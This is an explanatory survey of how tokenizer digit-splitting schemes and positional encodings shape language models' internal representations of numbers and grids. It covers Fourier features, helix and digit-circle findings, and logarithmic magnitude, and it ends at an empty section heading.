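# How tokenization and positional encoding shape the way language models represent numbers and space

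## How do digits and layout reach a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens (units such as word pieces or groups of digits) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. A positional encoding then gives the network information about each token's position in the sequence. Engineers choose the tokenizer and the positional encoding before training starts and usually don't change them afterwards.

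The way a tokenizer splits text is easy to ignore in ordinary prose, but it matters more for numbers and spatial layouts because their meaning depends on exact structure. A digit's value depends on its place, and a maze depends on which cells touch. A person who reads 8302080 sees seven digits, while one model receives seven tokens and another receives three. A person who looks at a maze on a page sees that one cell lies under another, but a model receives the maze as a single sequence of tokens. It is an open question whether these differences change what a model learns about quantity and space, or only the form in which it receives the same problem.

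### From text to the next token

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, describe the first steps in turning text into a model's input. A tokenizer has a vocabulary, a list of strings with an integer ID for each, and it splits any input into strings from that list, called tokens. Each ID selects one row of a table of vectors. That row is the token's embedding, and training sets its values. Nothing in the table links the row for 153 to the row for 154. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, ask how often 153 would have to appear in the training text before a model could "know" how it differs from 154.

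The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. The vector at a token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position's vector separately. The attention step computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$ from each hidden state. For position $t$, the score of an earlier position $s$ is $q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of entries in the query vector. The layer turns these scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one entry, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

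Because of that last step, the vocabulary also determines how much of an answer the model has to produce in one pass. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, think most researchers overlook this effect. To answer 347 + 231, a model with single-digit tokens emits 5, then 7, then 8, choosing each time among ten digits. A model with three-digit tokens has to choose 578 from a thousand candidates in one pass. A random guesser would succeed once in a thousand tries either way, but the training signal differs. The single-digit model gets a separate correction for each digit, while a wrong three-digit token doesn't show which digit was wrong.

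### Three ways to write 8302080

The number 8302080 comes from an addition problem in *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024). A tokenizer that splits every digit turns it into 8|3|0|2|0|8|0. One that groups digits in threes from the left gives 830|208|0, and one that groups them from the right gives 8|302|080.

The last two both use three tokens, but the tokens have different place values. Under left-to-right grouping, 830 is in ten-thousands, 208 is in tens and 0 is in ones. If the number had one more digit at the end, 830 would be in hundred-thousands and 208 in hundreds. Under right-to-left grouping, the last token always covers the ones, tens and hundreds, and the one before it is always in thousands.

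Early tokenizers had no rule for numbers. They used byte pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a body of text until the vocabulary is full. Whether a number gets its own token therefore depends on how often it occurred in that text. OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2, has single tokens for 819 of the 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999, according to a table in *Convergent Evolution* (2026). Singh and Strouse plotted which numbers have single tokens in GPT-3 and found similar gaps, with no clear pattern. The tokenizer could therefore split two four-digit numbers at different points.

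Google's PaLM and Meta's first Llama models solved this by splitting numbers into single digits, so ten tokens cover every number. OpenAI instead gave GPT-3.5 a token for every string of one, two or three digits, 1,110 in all. *SuperBPE* (2025) traces the three-digit convention to GPT-3.5 and says Llama 3 and OLMo 2 later used it. GPT-4o uses it too, and its splitting rule, reprinted in *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026), cuts 1234567 into 123|456|7.

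New models still differ in how they split numbers. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer for Japanese, English, Chinese and Korean that splits numbers into single digits, while *Motif 3* (2026) uses groups of one to three digits. The scheme can also change within a model family. Microsoft's Phi-3 used single digits, but *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) finds that Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini encode every number up to 999 as one token, so the family name alone is a poor guide to the scheme.

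Singh and Strouse listed Claude 2.1 under plain BPE, but that entry is out of date. Anthropic does not publish the current tokenizer, so outsiders have to infer it. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used Anthropic's token-counting service and found that the counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 fit three-digit groups from the start of the number. Token counts are better evidence of the groups' size than of their direction, since seven digits make three tokens whichever end the grouping starts from. But *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which works from a reconstruction of Claude's splitting rule, reports that Claude groups digits the same way as GPT-4o.

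Right-to-left grouping is rarer. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that they chose it for a 400-billion-parameter model so that each three-digit token would have a consistent place value. Their first pattern for finding the groups had to look ahead to the end of the number, so the tokenizer took minutes to process a single sample from documents with very long digit strings. They replaced it with a three-stage procedure that splits runs of up to 510 digits in the same way.

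| Scheme | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, from BPE alone | GPT-2 | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| | GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1, first OLMo | Singh and Strouse |
| Single digits | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, first Mistral | Singh and Strouse |
| | Qwen 3, Gemma 2, Phi-3, Mistral's later Tekken tokenizer | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| | LLM-jp-4 | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* |
| Groups of up to three, left to right | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Singh and Strouse |
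| | GPT-4o | *Faster Superword Tokenization* |
| | Llama 3, OLMo 2 | *SuperBPE* |
| | gpt-oss (OpenAI's open models) | Dutulescu and colleagues |
| | Phi-4 | *LLM-as-Jev* |
| | Motif 3 | *Motif 3* |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5, Fable 5.1 (inferred) | Desyatirikov |
| Groups of up to three, right to left | Trinity Large | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| | SuperBPE research models | *SuperBPE* |

"Groups of three" in the table means that a token can hold at most three digits, and a vocabulary may lack some of the groups that the rule allows. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "username12345", which the rule splits into "username", "123" and "45". If the vocabulary has no entry for "123", the model receives "1", "23" and "45" instead.

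Grouping digits from the right aligns whole numbers by place value, but decimals should be grouped from the left, so that the first group always starts at the tenths. *Benford's Curse* (2025) shows a multi-digit tokenizer splitting 2718281.828459045 from the left on both sides of the point, into 271|828|1 before it and 828|459|045 after it. A rule that grouped every run of digits from the right would instead misalign decimals, splitting those of 0.8284 into 8|284.

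Tokenizers also differ in how a number's digit count affects its token count. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that 9, 10, 99 and 100 are one token each in Llama 3, but one, two, two and three tokens in Gemma and Qwen. Going from 99 to 100 therefore adds a token in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama 3 the token count stays the same, so any information about the extra digit has to come from the token's embedding.

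### How order reaches the model

The attention score above does not depend on where $t$ and $s$ are in the sequence. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, proves that if nothing else supplies the position, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Such a network processes 12 and 21 as the same two digits, regardless of their order.

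The oldest remedy adds a position vector $p_i$ to the embedding of the $i$-th token. In a learned absolute encoding, training sets one such vector for each position, up to a maximum length. The sinusoidal encoding computes the vectors from a formula instead:

$$p_{i,2k}=\sin(\omega_k i),\qquad p_{i,2k+1}=\cos(\omega_k i),\qquad \omega_k=10000^{-2k/d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding and $k$ runs from 0 to $d/2-1$. Each pair of coordinates works like a clock hand. The fastest goes round about every six tokens, and the slowest takes around 60,000.

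Rotary encoding (RoPE) adds nothing to the embedding. Inside each attention layer it takes the coordinates of the query and the key two at a time and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. For the $j$-th pair at position $m$ the turn is

$$R_m^{(j)}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta_j & -\sin m\theta_j\\ \sin m\theta_j & \cos m\theta_j\end{pmatrix},$$

with a different fixed speed $\theta_j$ for each pair. Write $R_m$ for all these turns together. The score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ becomes

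$$(R_m q)^\top(R_n k)=q^\top R_m^\top R_n k=q^\top R_{n-m}\,k,$$

because turning back by $m$ steps and forward by $n$ is the same as turning by $n-m$. For a given query and key, then, only the distance between the two tokens matters, and moving both along by a hundred positions leaves the score as it was.

Some models use no positional encoding in some or all of their layers. They can still get information about token order from the causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. Cirrincione's theorem does not rule this out, because its proof lets every position attend to every other, and models that generate text do not. In the first layer, the last token still attends to an unordered set of tokens. But that layer makes each earlier hidden state depend on which tokens came before it, so from the second layer on, the vectors contain some information about order. Trinity Large combines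 both approaches in a repeating group of four layers. The first three use rotary encoding and attend only to a nearby window, and the fourth uses no positional encoding and attends to all tokens so far.

In all of these schemes, positions are counted in tokens, so changing the tokenizer also changes the positions. The number 8302080 takes up seven positions when it is split into single digits but three when its digits are grouped, which puts the text after it four positions closer to the text before it.

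### A grid becomes a line

Two rows of a small maze show what this does to space. Suppose that every cell and every line break is one token:

```
row 0:   #  .  .  #  .      positions 0  1  2  3  4    line break 5
row 1:   .  .  #  .  .      positions 6  7  8  9 10    line break 11
```

The cell at position 2 is one token away from the cell to its right, at position 3, and six tokens away from the cell beneath it, at position 8. In a grid of width $W$, the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ is at position $r(W+1)+c$, so a step to the right is always one token and a step down is $W+1$. In a grid with twenty columns, a step down is 21 tokens. If the cells are separated by spaces, as they often are, and each space is its own token, the distances become 2 and 40. Rotary encoding gives a model a direct way to attend a fixed number of tokens back, which is useful for finding the cell above as long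 as the grid's width stays the same, since the distance to that cell depends on the width.

The tokenizer can break even this regularity. If the maze uses 1 for a wall and 0 for a path, a tokenizer with three-digit groups splits the row 10110 into 101|10, so the first three cells share one position. Tokenizers also differ in how they handle whitespace. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, two older multilingual tokenizers, those of mBERT and XGLM, reduce line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space, which destroys a drawn grid before it reaches the model. GPT-2's tokenizer gives each whitespace character its own token, while LLM-jp-4's preserves repeated whitespace but has dedicated tokens for common runs of it, so eight spaces of indentation may take up fewer than eight positions.

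### Looking inside a model

Claims about what a model has learned rest on three tools. A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some property, such as the tens digit of a sum, from the model's hidden states. If it succeeds on examples outside its training data, the hidden states contain the property in a form the probe can read, but the model may not use it. Failure is even weaker evidence because, as Baeumel and colleagues say of their own results, a probe measures how easily one can decode information, and a failed probe does not show that the information is missing.

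A causal intervention tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher edits the hidden state while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For instance, one can run a model on 347 + 231, store a hidden state, and paste it into the same place during a run on 347 + 251. If the answer changes from 598 to 578, the stored vector carried the information the model needed. A poorly chosen edit can produce a vector that the model would never produce by itself, in which case the output reveals little about how the model normally works.

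Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a property to look for. It is a second network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a long list of features $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from the list. In a common version, training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector and the second term penalises active features. The researcher then names a feature based on the inputs that activate it, for example "numbers ending in 5". The name is an interpretation, and an SAE of another size may divide the same hidden states differently. Researchers therefore need evidence from an intervention before they can say that the model relies on a feature.

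### Three kinds of effect

When an encoding makes a difference, it may change (1) only the input to a trained model, (2) the geometry in which a model stores the same information, or (3) the algorithm a model learns or the information it stores.

An experiment on a single trained model can establish (1). Singh and Strouse could send only text to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they wrote numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, which forces the groups to start from the right. The models then added more accurately. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places gave largely the same result, so the gain probably doesn't depend on commas looking familiar. It also doesn't seem to come from extra tokens giving the model more room to compute, because neither putting separators at the left-to-right boundaries nor padding the problem with spaces recovered it. This is good evidence that the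 form of the input affects how well those models add. Because the weights never changed, the experiment can't show what a model would have learned if all the numbers in its training text had been grouped from the right.

Claim (2) concerns how information is arranged. Two models might both represent a number's last digit, one as ten unrelated directions and the other as ten points around a circle. To show that the encoding caused the difference, a researcher has to recover the same information from both models, find it arranged differently, and see the arrangement change with the encoding across several training runs. Claim (3) requires stronger evidence that the models compute different intermediate results, that they compute them at different stages, or that one lacks something the other has. A gap in accuracy is not enough, since a model can run the same algorithm less reliably. Interventions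 and tests on problems unlike the training ones help provide this evidence.

Testing both claims requires models trained with different encodings but otherwise alike, because geometry and algorithms come from the weights, which rewriting the prompt doesn't change. A rewritten prompt does change the hidden states and might trigger a different procedure, but only one the model had already learned in training.

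Comparing two published models doesn't isolate the effect of how they split numbers. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 treat digits differently, but Altıntaş and colleagues point out that they also differ in training data, training length and architecture. This mistake is common. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 11 mentioned how the models under study split numbers, while 83 compared models across single-digit and multi-digit schemes without mentioning the difference.

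Even retraining models with different tokenizers cannot quite hold everything else fixed. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, data mixture and starting values, but gave each a different tokenizer. Each model read about 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-by-byte tokenizer and 471 for Gemma 2's. Giving every model the same amount of text would have meant different numbers of training steps, which they judged worse, though they trained four models that way as a check. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, also trained models that differ only in their tokenizers, but separately varied the splitting rule, the learning algorithm and the text from which the tokenizer learns its vocabulary. That comes closer to isolating the effect of a digit rule than swapping one finished tokenizer for another.

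Baeumel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition and varied the input and output tokenization separately. Some models took single digits as input and produced three-digit tokens, others did the reverse, and two more groups used the same scheme for both. All the models shared a vocabulary of 1,003 tokens, so the architecture stayed the same. Numbers were written in reverse, with the units digit first. Models with the same output scheme learned and performed similarly, regardless of their input scheme. Probes at the equals sign also gave results that depended on the output scheme. In models that produce single digits, the probes could recover the units digit of the sum but did little better than chance on the tens and hundreds. In models that produce three-digit tokens, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer.

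This is evidence for (3), and it points to a cause on the output side, where few people had looked. It comes only from probes of four-layer networks, and when a probe can't read a result yet, we can only infer that the network hasn't computed it yet. Nobody can rerun the test on an existing commercial model, because those models use the same tokenizer for input and output.

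## What shapes do numbers take inside language models?

A network could store 108 as a single quantity, with larger numbers lying further along one direction in its hidden states. It could store the digits 1, 0 and 8 separately. Or it could store remainders, such as 0 when 108 is divided by 2, 3 when divided by 5 and 8 when divided by 10. Researchers have found evidence for each of these in trained models, sometimes in the same model, and much of that evidence is easier to reconcile than it first appears.

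### Remainders and a rough size

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers at most 260, until it answered 99.74% of unseen problems correctly.

To see what each layer contributed, researchers applied the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into a score for every token to the output of each attention and feed-forward step. This gave a score for every possible answer from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, the feed-forward step in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and the attention step in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10.

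A Fourier transform rewrites such a list of scores as a sum of waves, each with its own period. Most of the short-period waves had amplitudes close to zero, but those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every 10 numbers, so it is a sum of waves with periods 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 (the 2.5 above) and 10/5. Zhou and colleagues therefore found four of the five waves that can single out a last digit. The fifth, with a period of about 3.3, appeared when they trained the model on multiplication.

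The feed-forward steps also produced strong long waves, which raise the scores of all numbers near the answer. With only the period-520 wave, the model almost never gave the exact sum, but its guesses clustered around the correct value. With only the period-2 wave, its answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then removed groups of waves, replacing each output with the nearest vector that lacked them. They drew the line between long and short at a period of about 10.4. The model's accuracy after each removal was:

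| Waves removed | From attention only | From feed-forward only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also differed in kind. Without long waves in the feed-forward steps, the model's answers were off by multiples of 10, so the last digit was still right. Without short waves in the attention steps, the answers were off by less than 6. The feed-forward steps therefore supply the rough size, and the attention steps supply most of the information about the last digit. The feed-forward steps must supply some of that information too, because removing the short waves from both does far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

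GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models given four worked examples in the prompt but no extra training, showed the same periods. For closed models, Zhou and colleagues could examine only the answers. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM 2's. This pattern fits their account, but a model that added column by column and got one column wrong would make the same kind of error.

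The waves were already present in the embeddings of the pretrained models. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, they found no waves, and the model reached only 94.44% accuracy, with every error within 2 of the correct answer. A smaller GPT-2 trained the same way reached 53.95%, but it reached 100% in all five runs when given fixed, pretrained embeddings. The pretrained embeddings make exact addition easier to learn, but these results don't show whether their waves come from the text or the tokenizer.

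### A helix, and addition by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without training them further. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. After GPT-J's first layer, the hidden states for numbers had strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. They also had a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 formed a nearly straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two in one formula for the hidden state of a number $a$:

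$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top,\qquad B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big],$$

with periods $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$. Regression on the model's hidden states supplies the matrix $C$, which places these nine terms in the model's much larger space. With one period, the formula describes a helix, like a coiled spring: the number goes round a circle while it moves along a line. With four periods, four circles share the same line. The period of 100 is partly an assumption. Its wave was large, but Kantamneni and Tegmark also chose it because people count in tens.

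To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it with the wrong first number, replaced that number's hidden state with the right number's, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. They then repeated the test with the nine-term helix reconstruction in place of the real hidden state. At the best layer, the real state raised the score by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. The four circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial in $a$ by only 3.09. The helix also did better than nine directions from principal component analysis, which raised the score by 6.13, even though that method picks the directions in which the hidden states vary most.

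The controls support this. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the rest, while one fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Deleting the helix directions hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole hidden state. But the helix did worse than principal component analysis when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve $x-a=0$, so GPT-J's hidden states contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

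Their account of how the model adds is called the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks that add numbers on a circle. Each period is a dial. A number sets the dial to an angle of $360°\times a/T$, and adding two numbers adds their angles. For 67 + 58:

| Component | 67 | 58 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 360° = 0° | ends in 0 or 5 |
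| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 540° = 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 241.2° | 208.8° | 450° = 90° | ends in 25 |
| Line | 67 | 58 | 125 | near 125, so not 25 |

This method doesn't carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the period-100 dial already includes the units. If the model could read that dial perfectly, it would need only that dial and a rough idea of the number's size. But one unit moves the dial by only 3.6°, so an error of 2° turns 125 into 126 or 124. One unit moves the period-10 dial by 36°, so an error of 2° doesn't change the digit. Once the model has the last digit from the shorter-period dials, it only needs the period-100 dial to separate 125 from 115 and 135.

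The model's mistakes are consistent with this account. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failed carrying caused the low answers and found no sign of it. They suspect that models use circles because circles tolerate noise. A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly ($R^2=0.997$), but adding numbers along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100, compared with more than 80% for the model.

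GPT-J seems to add numbers in stages. A small set of attention heads, which are the parts of each attention step that attend separately, copies both numbers' helices to the last token. These heads are mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer.

That seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who concluded that attention computes the last digit. The models differ and may add in different ways. But Kantamneni and Tegmark also found late attention heads that move the finished sum from earlier feed-forward steps to the output. If GPT-2-XL has such heads, removing short waves from attention would make the model get the last digit wrong even if attention never computed it.

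Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines two angles into one, though they suspect that the model uses identities such as $\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B$. The evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition. The helix of the sum accounted for less of its behaviour than it did for the other two, and they think it likely that Llama uses a modified algorithm.

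### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) begins with the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100, whereas a model that stored each number as one slightly noisy quantity should produce near misses. Such a model should also distinguish 121 from 171 more easily than from 122, but Llama was about equally accurate at choosing the larger number whichever single digit differed: 94% for the units, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds.

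They then trained a separate probe for each digit. A digit $t$ in base $b$ corresponds to a point on a circle,

$$\mathrm{circle}_b(t)=\big[\cos(2\pi t/b),\ \sin(2\pi t/b)\big],$$

and the probe is a matrix with two rows that maps the hidden state at the number's last token as close as possible to that point. The angle of the result gives the predicted digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, tested them on the other 200, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

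Accuracy was low in the first few layers. From layer 3 on, it averaged 91% in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, and in Mistral's best layer the probes recovered all 200 test numbers. These results are for base 10. Base 5 was a distant second, and most other bases stayed below 20%. When Levy and Geva put the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions, the probe was right less than 1% of the time.

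The two models gave similar results, which is striking because Mistral splits numbers into single digits, while Llama uses one token for 347, and that token's ID contains no information about the digits.

The probe is better evidence that the model encodes digits than that it arranges them in a circle, because a matrix could map the ten digits to points on a circle even if they lay along ten unrelated directions. Levy and Geva do have some evidence of a circular arrangement. When they averaged Llama's hidden states over all numbers with the same tens digit, the ten averages formed a circular pattern in the two directions of greatest variation.

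Their intervention also depends on the circle, because opposite points are five digits apart. They gave Llama prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the two coordinates that the tens probe reads. This should turn the 7 into a 2 and the answer into 325. Across all numbers from 0 to 999, the answer changed exactly as intended in 15% of cases when they edited the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half the answers came close. A comparable edit along a single direction for value worked less than 1% of the time.

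That is well above chance, but most edits still failed. Levy and Geva also had to multiply the edited part by 19, the largest factor at which Llama still answered with a number. A hidden state changed that much may be unlike any the model normally produces. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test is stronger evidence that a model uses circles, because it recovers most of the effect of a real hidden state.

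Number words can test whether this code belongs to the number or to the way it is written. Llama receives "22" as a single token but "twenty-two" as pieces of words that contain no digits. Levy and Geva applied their probes, without retraining, to the words from "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy peaked in layer 14, where the probes correctly identified 35 of the 51 numbers (68.6%). Since the two spellings share no tokens, the model must have learned to convert both into a partly shared code. The figure is the best of 32 layers on a small set of small numbers, so it probably overstates the probes' accuracy somewhat. The peak also comes much later than layer 3, perhaps because the model needs more steps to assemble a number from words.

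### Size and spelling

Positions on a circle repeat, so they can't represent a number's overall size. Researchers disagree about whether models space numbers evenly by size or place larger ones closer together. Zhu, Dai and Sui trained linear probes and concluded in 2025 that models encode value linearly. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) tested for the logarithmic number line that psychologists attribute to people, on which 10 is as far from 1 as 100 is from 10, and found logarithmic spacing.

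Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether models space numbers linearly or logarithmically by measuring the distances between hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. The distance between two numbers should grow with $|a-b|$ if the spacing is linear and with $|\log a-\log b|$ if it is logarithmic. In Llama 3 8B's best layers, the logarithmic formula explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance and the linear one 14 to 32%. The logarithmic formula also fit better in every later layer of Llama and Mistral 7B, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, though the fit there was looser.

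Cacioli argues that this is compatible with the linear probes, because a probe can recover values from a smooth curve that isn't straight. That seems right, but the precision needed for a probe to succeed also varies. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trains its probes to predict $\log_2$ of a number. On that scale, mistaking 1 for 2 is an error of 1, while mistaking 999 for 1,000 is an error of about 0.001. A probe could therefore score very well and still be too imprecise for exact addition.

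Cacioli's results are not evidence against periodic features. Cacioli planned to test for leftover periodic structure only if the smooth formulas fitted badly. They always fitted well enough, so Cacioli never ran the test. The 26 numbers were also poorly suited to finding periodic structure, because every one above 15 ends in 0 and so falls at the same point on the period-10 circle.

It is less clear that models use the logarithmic spacing. Cacioli asked Llama to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" while pushing its hidden states along a direction for magnitude. At layer 5, this shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the push had barely more effect than a random one. The later layers may use magnitude in a way that a push along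 one direction can't change.

Models also treat numbers as strings of characters. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance and edit distance. Edit distance is the fewest characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, so 100 and 200 are one edit apart. On average, logarithmic distance explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%.

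The influence of spelling depended on how the numbers were written in the prompt. When they were written as str(100) and str(200), which in programming marks them as text, edit distance explained 31%. Writing them as int(100) and int(200), which marks them as integers, reduced spelling's influence but didn't remove it, since edit distance still explained 16%.

The confusion can lead to wrong answers. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a concentration of 785 parts per million and had to choose between 685 and 791. In problems like this, Llama 3.1 8B picked the number with the more similar spelling (here, 685) 37% of the time, and 47% of the time when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o did so only 0.02% and 0.41% of the time, respectively. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model.

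### One code or several?

Most of these findings could describe the same code. Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit is the same as Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with period 10, and a Fourier transform of a code for the units digit produces the short waves that Zhou and colleagues found.

The tens digit is less straightforward. A circle for the tens digit puts every number from 60 to 69 at the same point, while a circle with period 100 spreads them over a tenth of a turn. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a period-100 helix without the numbers that end in 3, and those numbers fell roughly where a smooth circle would put them, with 93 between 89 and 95. Levy and Geva's probes, which were used on other models, predict only the digit, so they don't rule out a smooth circle in those models.

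Digit circles might also explain much of the string-like similarity. The numbers 785 and 685 occupy the same points on the circles for units and tens and differ only in the hundreds, so a model with this code would represent them similarly without storing their spelling separately. None of these studies tests that link. Digit circles couldn't explain all of the similarity measured by edit distance, because inserting a digit can shift other digits to new places.

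Logarithmic size is harder to fit in. In an ideal helix, with round circles at right angles to one another and to the line, the distance between two numbers depends only on their difference $\Delta$:

$$d^2=c^2\Delta^2+\sum_T 4r_T^2\sin^2(\pi\Delta/T),$$

where $c$ is the spacing along the line and $r_T$ the radius of each circle. That makes 1 and 10 exactly as far apart as 91 and 100. On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 10 are about 24 times further apart. The helix and the logarithmic scale can't both be complete descriptions of the same hidden states, though a model could hold a helix together with some other record of size.

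In GPT-J, there is a sharp break between numbers below 100 and those from 100 up. The number of digits is itself a crude logarithmic scale, so some of the logarithmic spacing could come from the model keeping numbers of different lengths apart. Cacioli checked for this and found that digit count explained 8 to 15% of the variation in distance, while logarithmic size explained 55 to 63%.

The exact shape of the size component may not matter much, at least for addition. GPT-J adds almost as well when the line is removed from its helix, and the period-100 circle already roughly indicates size for numbers below 100.

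### What the tokenizer lets a researcher measure

A Fourier transform over a model's number embeddings needs one vector for each number, so it can cover only an unbroken run of single-token numbers. The length of that run differs between models. Some numbers are not single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so Zhou and colleagues could use only the numbers from 0 to 520.

| Model | Run of single-token numbers | Studied by |
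|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 0–520 | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-J | 0–361, with a space in front | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0–557 | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Llama 3 8B | 0–999 | Levy and Geva; Cacioli |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–999 | Kantamneni and Tegmark; Marjieh and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 0–9 | Levy and Geva; Cacioli |

Marjieh and colleagues write that all six of their models encode every number from 0 to 999 as one token. That is doubtful for Mixtral 8x22B, which comes from the same company as Mistral 7B. Their ratings are most interesting for the models where the claim is true. If 100 and 200 are unrelated entries in the vocabulary, a model that rates them as similar in spelling must have learned from text how its tokens are spelled.

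Even the length of the run can change the result. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a clear peak at period 2 with 360 numbers, but it disappeared when they added one more. A transform over $N$ numbers contains only waves with periods $N/k$ for whole numbers $k$, and since 361 is odd, no wave has a period of exactly 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept period 2 in the helix because their interventions showed that it mattered.

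Mistral has no embedding for 347, only for 3, 4 and 7. The whole number is represented only in the hidden states, after attention has moved information about the 3 and the 4 to the position of the 7. This is why Levy and Geva took the hidden state at the last token, and probably why their probes did badly in the earliest layers. The same applies to half of their numbers in Llama, which splits 1234, for example, into 123 and 4.

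When a model splits numbers into single digits, the last token is the units digit, so the input at that position repeats every ten numbers even before training. A period of 10 in the hidden states there mostly reflects the tokenizer. In Llama, the embeddings of 7, 17 and 347 are unrelated at the start of training, so the model has to learn the same pattern. In Mistral, probes at the last digit can also recover the tens and hundreds digits, which is more telling than a period of 10.

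The evidence for the Clock is narrower than the evidence from the digit probes. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it only on sums in which both numbers and the answer are single tokens. They expect a model such as Gemma 2, which splits every number into digits, to need extra steps to combine the digits.

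## Do periodic number features come from the text or from the tokenizer?

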